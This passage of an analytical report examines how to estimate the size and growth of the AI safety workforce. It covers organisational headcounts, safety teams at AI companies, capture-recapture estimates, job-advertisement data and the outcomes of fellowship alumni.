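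Anyone with limited time to check the table should start with the biggest rows. More than half of the technical rows have five FTEs or fewer, and these rows together make up only a fifth of the total. Five organisations make up more than a quarter: the UK's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), the evaluation group METR (31), Google DeepMind (30) and Goodfire, an interpretability company (29). Emailing those five to check their figures would improve the estimate more than finding another ten small groups.

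MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which mainly train or host researchers, have 48 technical FTEs between them. If any of those people are visitors from other listed organisations, the table counts them twice. Six organisations, including OpenAI and Epoch AI, appear in both the technical and non-technical tables. This doesn't affect the headcount if each person is in only one table, but the 70 technical and 45 non-technical rows cover about 108 organisations, not 115.

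### People outside safety organisations

The researcher who corrected the figure for the Center for Human-Compatible AI also objected to how the total was described. Many people work on AI safety at universities and other places that don't describe themselves as safety organisations, and some of them do little else. He expected leaving them out to have a larger effect than counting staff at safety organisations who work on other things, and he suggested calling the result "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". He also noted that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that use the term AI safety themselves. The technical table has one entry that is clearly Chinese, a research group at Peking University with 10 FTEs.

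McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. He gave the example of a language model researcher who spends part of the week testing models on ordinary benchmarks and part working on new alignment methods. His total would not include this person. He said he might add an "other" category, as he had in 2022.

The undercount is probably large, since most recent safety papers at major conferences have no known link to a safety organisation. But author counts are difficult to convert into FTEs, because neither a table of organisations nor a list of papers shows how much time each person spends on safety. If 1,000 academics each spent a tenth of their time on it, they would add 1,000 to a count of people but only 100 to a count of FTEs.

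Counting individuals directly avoids some of the bias toward organisations with "safety" in their descriptions. CSET used a large set of American employee profiles to estimate how many people develop AI systems at any employer. It defined these jobs by the skills they require and whether they contribute directly to building AI. The same approach would be harder for AI safety, because an engineer who tests models for dangerous behaviour may have the same job title as one who tests them for speed.

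### Safety teams at AI companies

Estimates of safety staff differ more for AI companies than for any other type of employer. McAleese's 2025 tables list 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, plus 10 governance staff at each of the last two, for a total of 105. In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) made her own rough estimate and concluded that the industry's safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short commentary on the column, gives her count as roughly 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees.

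Most of the difference appears to come from OpenAI, where one estimate is 15 technical staff and another is about 200 people. The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) reports how Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, described the company's safety groups during the court battle between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. They include an alignment team and a team that prepares for severe risks, but also people who build guardrails, write the policy for how models should behave and carry out investigations. A tracker of research on catastrophic risk would include only some of this work.

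Both figures for OpenAI could therefore be reasonable, even without any growth in the months between them. Putting them on one chart and reporting a thirteenfold increase would be a mistake. Replacing McAleese's 105 company staff with Olson's 373 would raise the field's total from about 1,100 to nearly 1,400, and the companies' share from 10% to 27%.

Team names are a poor guide to a company's staffing over time. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which had about 20 people and worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than humans, and later its AGI Readiness team. Kolter testified that other teams had taken on some of that research. Counting people by named team would record every member as lost, even if most had moved to other teams at the company, while the company's overall safety figure might show no loss even if the work had largely stopped. An accurate count would require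 finding out what the former members now do.

Mentat also points out that an average across the four companies hides a wide range, since xAI reportedly had a safety team of two or three. Percentages can also mislead because they depend on how many salespeople and other staff a company hires. Mentat mentions reports that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If its safety staff rose from 200 to 300 while its workforce doubled, their share would fall by a quarter. The number of safety staff is more useful for estimating how much safety work gets done, and their share is more useful for judging a company's priorities.

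*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tries to measure those priorities by the companies' research instead of their staffing. It calls the measurement accurate but says the link to the quantity of interest is dubious. Papers show what a team worked on, but companies choose which research to publish, and much of the work on guardrails and monitoring never becomes a paper.

### Filling in the past

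McAleese reports that technical safety staff grew by 21% a year. He estimated this from each organisation's size in 2025 and the year it started, assuming that its size had never changed, because he didn't have a staff count for each year from 2010 to 2025.

Google DeepMind, for instance, has 30 technical safety FTEs in the table and a founding date of 2010, so the chart includes 30 people there in every year since 2010. In 2022, McAleese had instead assumed that organisations add the same number of people each year. Under that assumption, DeepMind would start with one person in 2010 and add about 1.9 a year to reach 30 in 2025.

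| Year | Google DeepMind, constant size | Google DeepMind, equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 30 | 1 |
| 2015 | 30 | 10.7 |
| 2020 | 30 | 20.3 |
| 2025 | 30 | 30 |

DeepMind's growth is zero under the first assumption and averages 25% a year under the second. Neither assumption is based on information about how many safety researchers DeepMind employed before 2025.

Because this method holds each organisation's size constant at its 2025 level, the total changes only when an organisation opens or closes. The 21% growth rate therefore excludes hiring by existing organisations. It would not reflect a company expanding its safety team from 5 people to 50, but would rise slightly if a new group of three opened. The method also causes sudden jumps, such as the technical total nearly doubling from 56 in 2015 to 108 in 2016, because the table dates five organisations to 2016 and counts their full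 2025 staff from that year.

Applying both assumptions to the whole technical table, after removing the smaller Apart row, gives very different histories.

| Year | Constant size | Equal steps | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 25 | A reader active at the time recalls at most 30 people |
| 2016 | 108 | 34 | |
| 2022 | 396 | 158 | McAleese's 2022 count, about 220 in listed organisations |
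| 2025 | 614 | 614 | |

McAleese agreed with the reader that his figure for 2015 was too high. Assuming that organisations grew in equal steps fits that year much better, but gives a figure for 2022 that is lower than his count from that year. As McAleese acknowledged, many organisations hire quickly in their first two years and then level off, which the equal-steps assumption does not account for. Average growth from 2015 to 2025 is about 27% a year assuming constant sizes and 37% assuming equal steps.

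80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* implies much faster growth, from "a few dozen" people working full time in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. It describes this as an increase of 3,000%, or about 54% a year. McAleese's assumption of constant sizes gives 110 FTEs in 2017 for technical work alone. The two sources roughly agree about the present but disagree about 2017, for which nobody made a careful count.

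One reader compared the 21% growth rate with growth in AI capabilities research, which he put at 30–40% a year, and concluded that safety was growing more slowly. Part of his evidence was that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. McAleese's method would count OpenAI as having had 3,000 employees since it was founded, so its growth would be zero. Safety may be falling behind, but this comparison can't show it, because only the capabilities rate includes hiring within organisations.

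Another reader thought the curve was starting to flatten in 2025. McAleese replied that it was only September, so some of the year's new organisations did not exist yet. Closures also affect the curve. The table lists five technical organisations from 2025, with 24 FTEs, and three that closed in 2024, with 25 FTEs, which is enough to keep the total flat even if every other organisation was hiring. One of the three is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the non-technical table lists as a new advocacy organisation from 2024.

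The best remedy is to keep every dated estimate. If McAleese's next list gives figures for 2022, 2025 and 2027 for each organisation, readers will be able to see how much each one grew between those years and will need to assume only how that growth was spread over the intervening years. Old staff pages, which web archives often preserve, could fill some of the earlier gaps. Checking them for the five largest technical organisations would take an afternoon or two and replace much of the guesswork.

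### Do upward revisions mean the current figure is too low?

A LessWrong commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep rising. His 2022 model estimated fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and his 2025 model estimated more than 100 for the same year. Perhaps each new count adds people who had already been working in the field for years. If so, the latest count must also be missing people. From the size of past revisions, the commenter inferred that the true number of technical FTEs could be 50–100% higher than the current estimate of 600, or 900 to 1,200.

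McAleese said he revised the estimates because he had found more organisations and had switched from equal steps to constant sizes. Only the first reason supports the commenter's inference, and the second could explain the whole revision for 2016. Applying equal steps to the 2025 table gives 34 people for 2016, again below 50.

Comparing McAleese's two lists provides a better test. He listed 20 technical organisations in 2022, but his 2025 table has 39 that had started by then, so the first list contained only about half of them. The undercount of people was smaller, because some members of the missing groups were probably among the 80 people he added separately. If each organisation had been as large in 2022 as in 2025, the newer table would give 396 technical FTEs for 2022, about a third more than his original 300. That assumption almost certainly overstates the number of staff in 2022.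 A similar undercount in 2025 would put the true technical figure at up to about 800, below the commenter's range. It could be higher, since the 2025 list has no row for people outside the listed organisations.

### Newer and rival estimates

McAleese's September 2025 list, which counted 1,100 people, still appears to be the latest public count with a figure for each organisation, and it is probably well out of date. Fellowships alone could graduate more than 2,000 people in 2026, though nobody yet knows how many will find jobs in the field. If the field grew from 1,100 at the 21% annual rate, it would have about 1,400 people in December 2026. At the 40% rate implied by McAleese's two headcounts, it would have about 1,700. Both rates come largely from his methods, so this range is a rough guide at best. His earlier rate of 28% a year would have given only about 840 people by September 2025,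 though his count of 1,100 used a broader rule.

Other estimates are useful mainly because they are explicit about their uncertainty. In an estimate posted on LessWrong, 80,000 Hours put the number of people working directly to prevent an existential catastrophe from AI at about 400, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. It estimated that about 800 more worked in complementary roles, but called this figure highly uncertain. The field therefore had about 400 people or about 1,200, depending on whether supporting roles are counted.

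Few estimates separate people by the risk they work on. A reader asked Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, whether anyone had counted people working on misalignment separately from those working on misuse. The only number the reader remembered was about 200, from around 2021. McAleese's categories don't separate the two, because they mostly describe methods and subjects such as interpretability and language model safety. His "miscellaneous" category is among the largest.

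### Estimating how many organisations are missing

One reader told McAleese that his list was missing dozens of organisations and named several he had never come across. The overlap between two independent lists can be used to estimate how many organisations are on neither. Ecologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then see how many in a second catch are marked.

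Suppose one list has 70 organisations, another has 60, and 40 appear on both. The first compiler found 40 of the 60 organisations on the second list, or two-thirds. If that compiler also found two-thirds of all organisations, the full number is 70 divided by two-thirds, or 105. The usual formula makes a small correction that helps when the overlap is small:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of organisations on both, and N is the estimated total. With these lists, N = (71 × 61) / 41 − 1, which is about 105. The two lists together contain 70 + 60 − 40 = 90 organisations, so about 15 are missing. A 95% interval, which accounts only for chance, runs from roughly 93 to 117 organisations.

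The formula requires that being on one list doesn't make an organisation more likely to be on the other. Compilers break this condition when they copy names from each other's lists. Suppose the second compiler adds 15 organisations from the first list. The second list now has 75 names and the overlap is 55, so the estimate drops to about 95, although no organisation has closed and nobody has found a new one. If every name on the second list had come from the first, the estimate would be exactly 70, which would suggest that no organisations were missing.

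Lists of people and organisations in AI safety often copy data from one another because their compilers help each other. McAleese thanked Ryan Kidd of MATS for sharing data on organisations for the 2025 list, so comparing it with a list from MATS would probably make coverage look better than it is. In 2022 a reader complained that the 80,000 Hours problem profile and a widely read introduction to effective altruism both took their figure of about 300 people from AI Watch. Matching figures from the same database don't corroborate each other. The reader had also checked AI Watch and found that it lacked several well-known organisations, including the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

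Even compilers who never see each other's work tend to find the same well-known organisations. If there are 50 well-known organisations, of which each compiler finds 90%, and 100 obscure ones, of which each finds 20%, then each list has 65 names, and about 44 or 45 appear on both. The formula gives about 95 organisations, when there are 150. Estimating the well-known and obscure groups separately gives about 137. In practice, a compiler could make separate estimates for nonprofits, companies and university groups, or for each country.

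Mistakes in matching names have the opposite effect. FAR.AI may appear under that name on one list and under its older name, the Fund for Alignment Research, on another. If a compiler overlooks five such matches in the original example, the overlap falls from 40 to 35 and the estimate rises from 105 to 119. If one compiler specialised in universities and the other in nonprofits, their lists would also overlap too little, and the formula would give far too high a total.

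The result is a number of organisations, so converting it to a number of people requires another guess, about their size. Technical rows in McAleese's table have a mean of about 9 FTEs and a median of 5, but the organisations that both compilers missed are likely to be small. Fifteen missing organisations would add 75 people at the median size, or about 140 at the mean. Neither figure includes academics who belong to no safety organisation, because they could not have appeared on either list.

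## Reading job advertisements as a sign of demand

Counts of job advertisements are least useful for working out which skills are scarce. Training programmes and jobseekers use them for this because advertisements are public, dated and easy to copy.

### Advertisements, vacancies, hires and shortages

In June 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute advertised for a director to help lead its roughly 200 staff, offering £100,000 to £162,500 (*Director AISI*). The advertisement shows what the institute wanted at that time, but not whether it hired anyone. It could also lead to more than one hire, because the institute planned to keep a reserve list for up to a year and might fill later vacancies from it.

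A *vacancy* is an unfilled job. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts one only if a specific position exists with work to do, the job could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. It counts vacancies on the last business day of each month, so they are a stock. *Hires*, meaning everyone who joins the payroll during the month, are a flow. A job that stays open from January through March appears in three monthly counts of vacancies, even if the employer advertises it once and hires one person.

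Some job advertisements are "ghost jobs", for which the employer has no immediate or foreseeable vacancy. In *Why is it so hard to find a job now?*, Ng (2024) used language models to classify 269,347 interview reviews on Glassdoor and estimated that up to 21% of advertisements in the general labour market are ghost jobs. Ng did not check the reviews against what the employers did. One supposed sign of a ghost job is a slow process in which nobody asks about the applicant's abilities, but a disorganised employer with a real vacancy could prompt the same review.

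Ng also cites an economist at the jobs analytics firm Revelio Labs, who said that one in five postings led to no hire in 2018 and one in two in 2024. If AI safety employers had gone through the same change, they could have advertised 60% more jobs without hiring more people.

A *shortage* exists when employers cannot find enough suitable people at the pay they offer. Advertisements for a skill may be common just because the field employs many people who have it. Employers may also want staff they do not advertise for. When MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, some larger organisations had room for more people but could not get the positions approved.

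### The 80,000 Hours job board

Two analyses of AI safety hiring use data from the job board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser. The board posted an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, a rise of 67%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*. Monthly postings rose through 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a new high in January 2025. 80,000 Hours warns that it also became better at finding roles over the years, so employers' demand may have grown by less than 67%.

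Weronika Zurek, then on a fellowship for people who want to build up the field, obtained the board's records and analysed 3,654 AI safety and security postings from March 2023 to March 2026. Each posting has one to three skill tags, so the skill shares add up to more than 100%. Her AI company category covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek.

| Skill tag | All 3,654 postings | 645 postings at AI companies |
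|---|---|---|
| Research | 43.0% | 37.1% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 14.0% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 39.2% |
| Operations | 19.2% | 6.5% |
| Information security | 18.7% | 48.7% |

Her figures also give a rough idea of growth after 2024. She reports that 298 postings after 1 June 2024, or 12.2% of the total for that period, had a strategy tag. The board must therefore have listed about 2,440 roles in those 21 months, or about 115 a month. That is about a tenth more than the 2024 average, so the growth in postings seems to have slowed a lot.

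In September 2025 the board had more than 300 AI safety roles open, according to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025). If about 115 new roles appeared each month, a typical listing stayed open for two or three months. If employers left each advertisement up twice as long, the number of open roles would double even without any increase in the number of people they wanted to hire.

### What the editors choose to list

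The board's editors regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations and take suggestions. They usually spend less than a minute on each role if they know the organisation. 80,000 Hours says the board may list too few roles at new organisations, at large ones with too many vacancies to review, and outside the United States and Britain. The editors also list some jobs mainly because they teach useful skills, so not every posting is for work that reduces risk.

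Changes in the editors' priorities can look like changes in demand. Policy postings increased after mid-2023, and 80,000 Hours points out that this coincided with its decision to rank AI governance and policy as its top career path. Employers may well have wanted more policy staff, but the editors would also have had a reason to look harder for policy jobs.

The 48.7% for information security needs the same caution, because it is a share of the company jobs that the editors selected, and their policy is to leave out jobs that make frontier models more capable. If they also left out jobs protecting a company's systems, on the grounds that this is ordinary IT work, the share would collapse even if no company changed its plans. The demand is also concentrated in the six companies, since only about 12% of other postings have the information security tag. Zurek's later review, *Talent Constraints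 in AI Safety*, nonetheless cites the 48.7% as evidence of significant demand across the whole field.

Using a fixed panel of employers removes much of the editors' influence on the count. Whoever runs the tracker picks perhaps 40 organisations, copies every advertisement from their careers pages each month and applies the same inclusion rule throughout. Suppose a board's monthly postings rise from 63 to 105, but employers it covered in both years account for 60 postings in the first year and 72 in the second. Demand at those employers grew by 20%. The other 33 postings in the second year came from organisations that were new or that the editors had only just started checking, and the organisations' founding dates can show which.

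The author has to save a copy of each advertisement because many disappear when applications close. The advertisement for the AI Security Institute's director included a warning that this would happen.

### Large employers, changing tags and repeated postings

Of the 386 postings in Zurek's public-sector category, 215 come from the AI Security Institute. The other 171 give a very different picture of what governments want.

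| Skill tag | All public-sector postings | AI Security Institute | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 54.9% | 39.1% | 74.9% |
| Research | 48.2% | 54.4% | 40.4% |
| Software engineering | 23.6% | 33.0% | 11.7% |

Outside one institute in London, roughly one in nine government jobs in the field is open to software engineers. The first column shows nearly a quarter because it includes that institute.

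Publishing each result with and without the largest employer shows readers how much that employer affects it. Sometimes the effect is small. For example, Anthropic accounts for 253 of the 645 company postings, but leaving it out only raises the information security share from 48.7% to about 51%.

Comparing the number of postings between sectors is riskier. The Civil Service Commission requires British government departments to advertise jobs publicly, with some exceptions. A nonprofit can hire someone it already knows, so advertisements probably overstate the British government's share of hiring. Zurek's categories also leave out more than half of the postings, because she included only organisations she could classify with confidence. She counted 440 postings from nonprofits and 645 from AI companies, yet 80,000 Hours found that nonprofits had posted the most jobs for most of 2023 and 2024.

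The board's tags changed too. Until mid-2024 the operations tag included strategy jobs, which then got their own tag. Zurek gives 702 operations postings for the whole period, but only about 554 would have qualified under the newer, narrower meaning, according to an estimate made with the AI model Claude. The arithmetic behind that estimate implies that the operations tag appeared on about 27% of postings before the change and 15% after it. A chart of the raw tag would therefore show demand for operations staff almost halving in the summer of 2024, only because 80,000 Hours reorganised its labels. The easiest fix is to merge the two tags for the later period, counting each posting once even if it has both.

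Zurek did not remove "expressions of interest", in which an employer invites applications without a particular job in mind, but she believes there were few of them. Some employers also post the same job twice, and others use one advertisement to hire several people. A tracker can drop the expressions of interest and merge postings that have the same employer, title and location and appear within a few months of each other. It should still record how often each job reappeared, because an employer that advertises the same post three times in a year may be struggling to fill it.

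### Jobs that employers fill without advertising

The board lists few senior roles, but 80,000 Hours cautions that this may understate demand for them. Employers often tell its staff that they would love to hire people with decades of experience, but may not advertise those jobs. MATS Research found that organisations rely above all on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a colleague they trust. AI companies also give many of the jobs that build safety measures into their products to their own engineers, and might never advertise them.

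This weakens Zurek's conclusion that turning researchers into leaders is probably the wrong way to fill leadership roles. She bases it on 349 postings for such roles, of which only 8.6% had the research tag. But a research group that promotes one of its own scientists to director has no need to advertise, so the postings will tend to miss those cases. The tags are also incomplete, since they record only the most important skills. Just 52.4% of the leadership postings were tagged with management, though presumably the other directors and heads of department also have to manage people.

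Asking employers gives a different view of what is scarce. 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of organisations in the field. They had the most trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Researchers are not on that list, although research is the most common tag on the board. The board has no tag for Mandarin or citizenship, so even a perfect count of its tags would have missed those two shortages.

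People who run training programmes in the field report that research postings attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other postings may draw hundreds of applications but have only zero to five suitable candidates. They were announcing a programme to train non-researchers, so they had a reason to stress the problem, but their account fits the survey. The field still lacks senior researchers, whom the research tag groups with new graduates.

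The AI Security Institute allows a rough comparison of postings with hires. The board listed 215 jobs for it up to March 2026, about one for each of its roughly 200 staff. Most of those advertisements were therefore probably for real jobs, but the comparison can't show what share led to a hire. If 50 people had left since the institute started in 2023, it would have had to recruit about 250, more than the number of postings. Some staff may have transferred from elsewhere in government, and some advertisements may have produced several hires.

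Anyone tracking a fixed panel of employers could settle this by asking each one once a year how many people it hired and how many of those jobs it had advertised.

### CSET's count of AI development jobs

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, has tried to count AI jobs across the US economy. Its older method included every job in certain occupations and would now put the American AI workforce at nearly 28 million. Many other researchers count any posting that lists an AI skill, but CSET notes that this includes people who only use AI tools. Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, instead used the duties in each advertisement to find jobs that help build AI systems.

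Experts labelled 1,023 postings by asking whether the role directly contributes to developing AI and whether it requires technical AI knowledge. A posting counted if the answer to the first question was a clear yes, so a project manager on a technical AI team was included. If the first answer was "maybe", the second had to be a clear yes. The researchers then wrote more than 60 rules, some using keyword searches and others using language model prompts. They labelled 50,000 more postings with these rules and trained a classifier on them.

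The classifier found 331,445 AI development postings in 2025, about 0.8% of all US postings that year. Job titles did not reliably indicate whether a posting was for AI development. Between 2010 and early 2026, 94% of postings for machine learning engineers were classified as AI development, but only 52% of postings for data scientists were.

The job postings in CSET's data fell in 2023, both in number and as a share of the total, while AI roles on the 80,000 Hours board were rising. Safety employers may have expanded during a bad year for technology jobs, but the board's editors may also have been finding more of the jobs that existed.

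Rathinam and Kinoshita estimate that 519,000 people in the United States worked in AI development in March 2026. They used employee profiles to find the number of people in each occupation, multiplied it by the share of that occupation's job postings that were for AI development, and added up the results. This assumes that AI jobs make up the same share of an occupation's employment as of its postings, which they acknowledge nobody has tested directly for AI roles.

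The assumption is likely to fail when one kind of work is growing quickly. For example, an occupation might have 1,000 workers, of whom 100 build AI. A tenth of each group leaves during the year, and employers advertise every replacement, along with 50 new AI jobs and no other new jobs. That makes 60 advertisements for AI jobs and 90 for other jobs, so AI accounts for 40% of the postings. At the end of the year the occupation has 1,050 workers, and the method would give an estimate of 420 AI workers, when there are actually 150.

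### What a count of safety jobs would need

A similar classifier for AI safety would first need its own version of CSET's two questions. The obvious questions are whether the job directly helps prevent the harms named in the inclusion rule, and whether it requires knowledge specific to that work. The experts would have to agree in advance on how to classify borderline cases, such as an engineer who maintains the filters on a chatbot.

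Tracking demand through job advertisements would also require the full text of each one. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026), an analysis of privacy jobs on LinkedIn, found that more than half of the postings mention AI and that employers often add AI governance to existing privacy roles. A search for job titles containing "AI safety" or "AI governance" would miss these roles. Much of the work is legal compliance, which a narrow definition of AI safety would exclude, but a reader can't tell that from a title such as "privacy counsel".

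The hardest problem is that safety jobs are rare. The 80,000 Hours board posted about 1,260 AI roles worldwide in 2024, while CSET's figures imply a total of about 41 million US job postings in 2025. CSET drew 56,000 postings to develop its classifier. A purely random sample of that size would contain about two safety jobs, even if every role on the board were in the US.

CSET dealt with a milder version of this by including extra postings that mention AI or machine learning. A safety project could do the same and add postings from known safety employers. It could also use the board's listings as examples, though a classifier trained only on those would reproduce the editors' preferences.

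False positives would be an even bigger problem than in a count of papers. If the classifier wrongly marked one ordinary posting in 10,000, it would produce more than 4,000 false safety jobs a year, over three times as many as the board lists. CSET's test could not detect an error rate that low, because it used only 108 postings, 63 of which were not AI development jobs. The classifier got seven of those 63 wrong. Searching only within CSET's 331,445 AI development postings would greatly reduce false positives but would also exclude most policy and operations jobs.

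Even a good classifier would only count advertisements. Using CSET's method to convert that count into a number of workers would probably produce a large overestimate, because safety work has been growing quickly and makes up a tiny part of every occupation it belongs to. Headcounts of organisations are a better basis for estimating the workforce, and the classifier could help by finding employers missing from the lists.

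## Following people between training, employers and fields

A headcount shows how many people an employer has on one date, but not where they came from or where former employees went. Finding that out requires following the same people over time.

### A table of moves

A career tracker starts with a fixed group, such as everyone who had worked in AI safety or applied to an AI safety training programme by January 2025. It records what each person was doing that month and a year later, using the same categories. Here is the result for 100 invented people. "Companies" means safety jobs at companies, and "other work" means anything outside AI safety.

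| Position in January 2025 | Training, 2026 | Nonprofits, 2026 | Companies, 2026 | Government, 2026 | Universities, 2026 | Other work, 2026 | Total, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| Nonprofits | 0 | 16 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 25 |
| Companies | 0 | 2 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| Government | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Universities | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 15 |
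| Other work | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Total, 2026 | 10 | 26 | 23 | 11 | 14 | 16 | 100 |

Nonprofits grew from 25 people to 26, but nine of the original group left and ten others joined. Government also grew by one, losing four of its ten people and gaining five. In total, 49 people changed category, although as few as 11 moves could have produced the same totals.

Dividing a cell by its row total gives the rate at which people made that move. Five of the 25 nonprofit staff, or 20%, went to companies, while two of the 15 company staff, or 13%, went the other way. Dividing by the column total gives the share of people at the destination who made that move. Six of the 26 people at nonprofits in 2026, or 23%, came from training, which is the figure a nonprofit needs when deciding where to recruit. Those six were 30% of the trainees, which is the figure a programme director needs.

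The table leaves out anyone who first took an interest in AI safety after January 2025, so its bottom row doesn't give the size of each sector in 2026. Adding a new starting group each year fixes that. The table also doesn't show when someone left a nonprofit in February and returned in November, and it counts a move from one nonprofit to another as staying. A table of real people would also need a column for those whose current position the tracker could not find.

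### What fellowships report

Much of the public career data on AI safety concerns fellowships, which give participants a few months of funding and usually a mentor. The best-known figure comes from MATS, which reported when advertising its ninth programme that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. More than 200 of them were at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the AI Security Institute. MATS did not give a response rate or define safety work. In its advertisement for the summer 2026 programme, it again gave about 80%, but for all 446 fellows so far, including people who had only just finished and might still be looking for a job.

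In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were doing alignment work, including 49% who had a job or internship and 29% who were doing research independently. Some independent researchers live on grants and others are between jobs, so someone tracking employment might report 49%, while someone tracking research effort would report 78%.

The timing of measurement also matters. MATS followed up with 36 fellows who had stayed on for a research extension in 2024. About five months later, 61% were working full time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work.

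The widest comparison, Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go*, covers 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships. Clay found that about 80% were working in AI safety, but he calls this result directional. He produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide what counted. The profiles include people who were still on a fellowship and leave out alumni who don't mention theirs on LinkedIn. He estimates that a third to a half of all alumni do.

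One reader pointed out that Clay had found only 218 of the 446 people MATS claimed, and suspected that many of the others had left AI and no longer thought the fellowship worth listing. Others might be senior enough to have removed it. Clay was somewhat reassured that his figure matched MATS's own 80%, but the match is weak support because a third of his profiles are from MATS and people who have left the field are harder to find by either method.

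Some programmes publish the names of alumni instead of the share who work in the field. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 people from a Cambridge-based fellowship that has supported more than 200. ERA chose them because they work on risks from advanced AI, so the list doesn't show how many of the others do.

Ordinary universities often handle this better. The University of Michigan School of Information's *2026 MADS Employment Report* (2026), which covers a master's degree in applied data science, states near the beginning that 150 students graduated and that the school knows what happened to 33% of them. That is a poor response rate, but readers can allow for it because the report discloses it.

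### How far non-response could change the answer

Suppose 60% of a programme's alumni reply to a survey and 80% of those who reply still work in AI safety. They make up 48% of all alumni (0.6 × 0.8). If none of the people who didn't reply are in the field, 48% is the true share. If all of them are, the true share is 48% plus the missing 40%, or 88%. With a response rate r and a share s among those who replied:

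lowest possible share = r × s

highest possible share = r × s + (1 − r)

The same calculation works for Clay's profiles, with coverage in place of the response rate.

| Data | Outcomes known | Share of those in AI safety | Possible share of all alumni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented survey | 60% | 80% | 48–88% |
| MATS survey, 2024 | 46% | 78% | 36–90% |
| Clay, if he found half of alumni | 50% | 80% | 40–90% |
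| Clay, if he found a third | 33% | 80% | 27–93% |

These ranges assume that every recorded answer is correct. The width of each range equals the share of people whose outcomes are unknown, whatever the others replied. If 80% of a programme's respondents report a given outcome, the programme would need replies from at least 87.5% of its alumni to guarantee that the true share is at least 70%.

Some of the roughly 85 MATS alumni who didn't answer the survey very likely work in AI safety. But people who have left the field have less reason to answer, so the true share working in it is probably below 78%. An analysis of a later MATS survey, which 123 alumni answered in 2025, likewise treats its results as an upper bound because the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni. The analysis also counted blank answers as "no", which would lower some of its percentages.

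A small amount of extra work can narrow the range a great deal. Suppose MATS had picked 30 of the 85 at random and kept calling, emailing and asking former mentors until it knew what all 30 were doing. If 18 of them, or 60%, worked in AI safety, the estimate for everyone would be:

0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × 0.60 = 0.68

Allowing for chance in choosing the 30, the true share would be roughly 60–76%, compared with 36–90% before. Sending the survey again to all 85 might bring just as many replies, but they would come from the people easiest to persuade.

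The organisers of AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory alignment course, avoided most of this problem by looking for everyone they had accepted in 2022. About 18 of those 342 people already worked on AI safety. Two years later, the organisers searched for all 342 online, sent out a survey, and found 123 who worked on it roughly full time. That is 36% of the people accepted, counting anyone they couldn't find as having left the field or never entered it. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 80%, because it comes from a part-time course for beginners and includes everyone accepted.

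### Why graduates are not new staff

AI safety fellowships were on course to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, perhaps twice as many as the whole field employed in late 2025. Adding these graduates to a headcount would be a mistake, partly because the same person can graduate more than once. Of the 647 fellows Clay looked at, 139 had done at least one other fellowship. Of those 139, 80 had done another before the one he was studying, 72 had done another after it, and 13 had done both. A reader added that, on average, 10% of each MATS cohort had already been through MATS.

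These shares are probably too low. Fellows are less likely to list programmes that are easier to get into, and people still on a fellowship have not yet had the chance to do another.

A second fellowship can be worthwhile, since some people need six months of funding and mentoring to change careers and others need only three. Repeat fellowships also show how people move between programmes. At ERA, 20.2% of fellows went on to another fellowship and 9.5% had come from one. At MATS, 6.9% went on to another and 15.1% had come from one. Clay's table of links between pairs of fellowships combines both directions, so it shows 13 links between ERA and the fellowship of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), but not how many people went each way.

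Some graduates worked in the field before their training, and others leave it afterwards. Existing staff leave too. Here is a hypothetical year that starts with 2,000 completed fellowships.

| | If 80% of newcomers find safety work | If 50% do |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowships completed | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Less second fellowships in the same year | −100 | −100 |
| Less people who already worked in the field | −200 | −200 |
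| Possible newcomers | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Newcomers who find safety work | 1,360 | 850 |
| Less existing staff who leave | −150 | −150 |
| Growth in headcount | 1,210 | 700 |

The 80% column is hard to believe for 2026. The 80,000 Hours board lists fewer than 1,400 AI roles a year, and many require more experience than a new fellow has. Some graduates will find doctoral places, grants or unadvertised jobs instead. But the 80% figure is based mostly on people who trained when fellowships were much smaller, and it could easily fall as more graduates compete for the same jobs.

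### Placement and the programme's own effect

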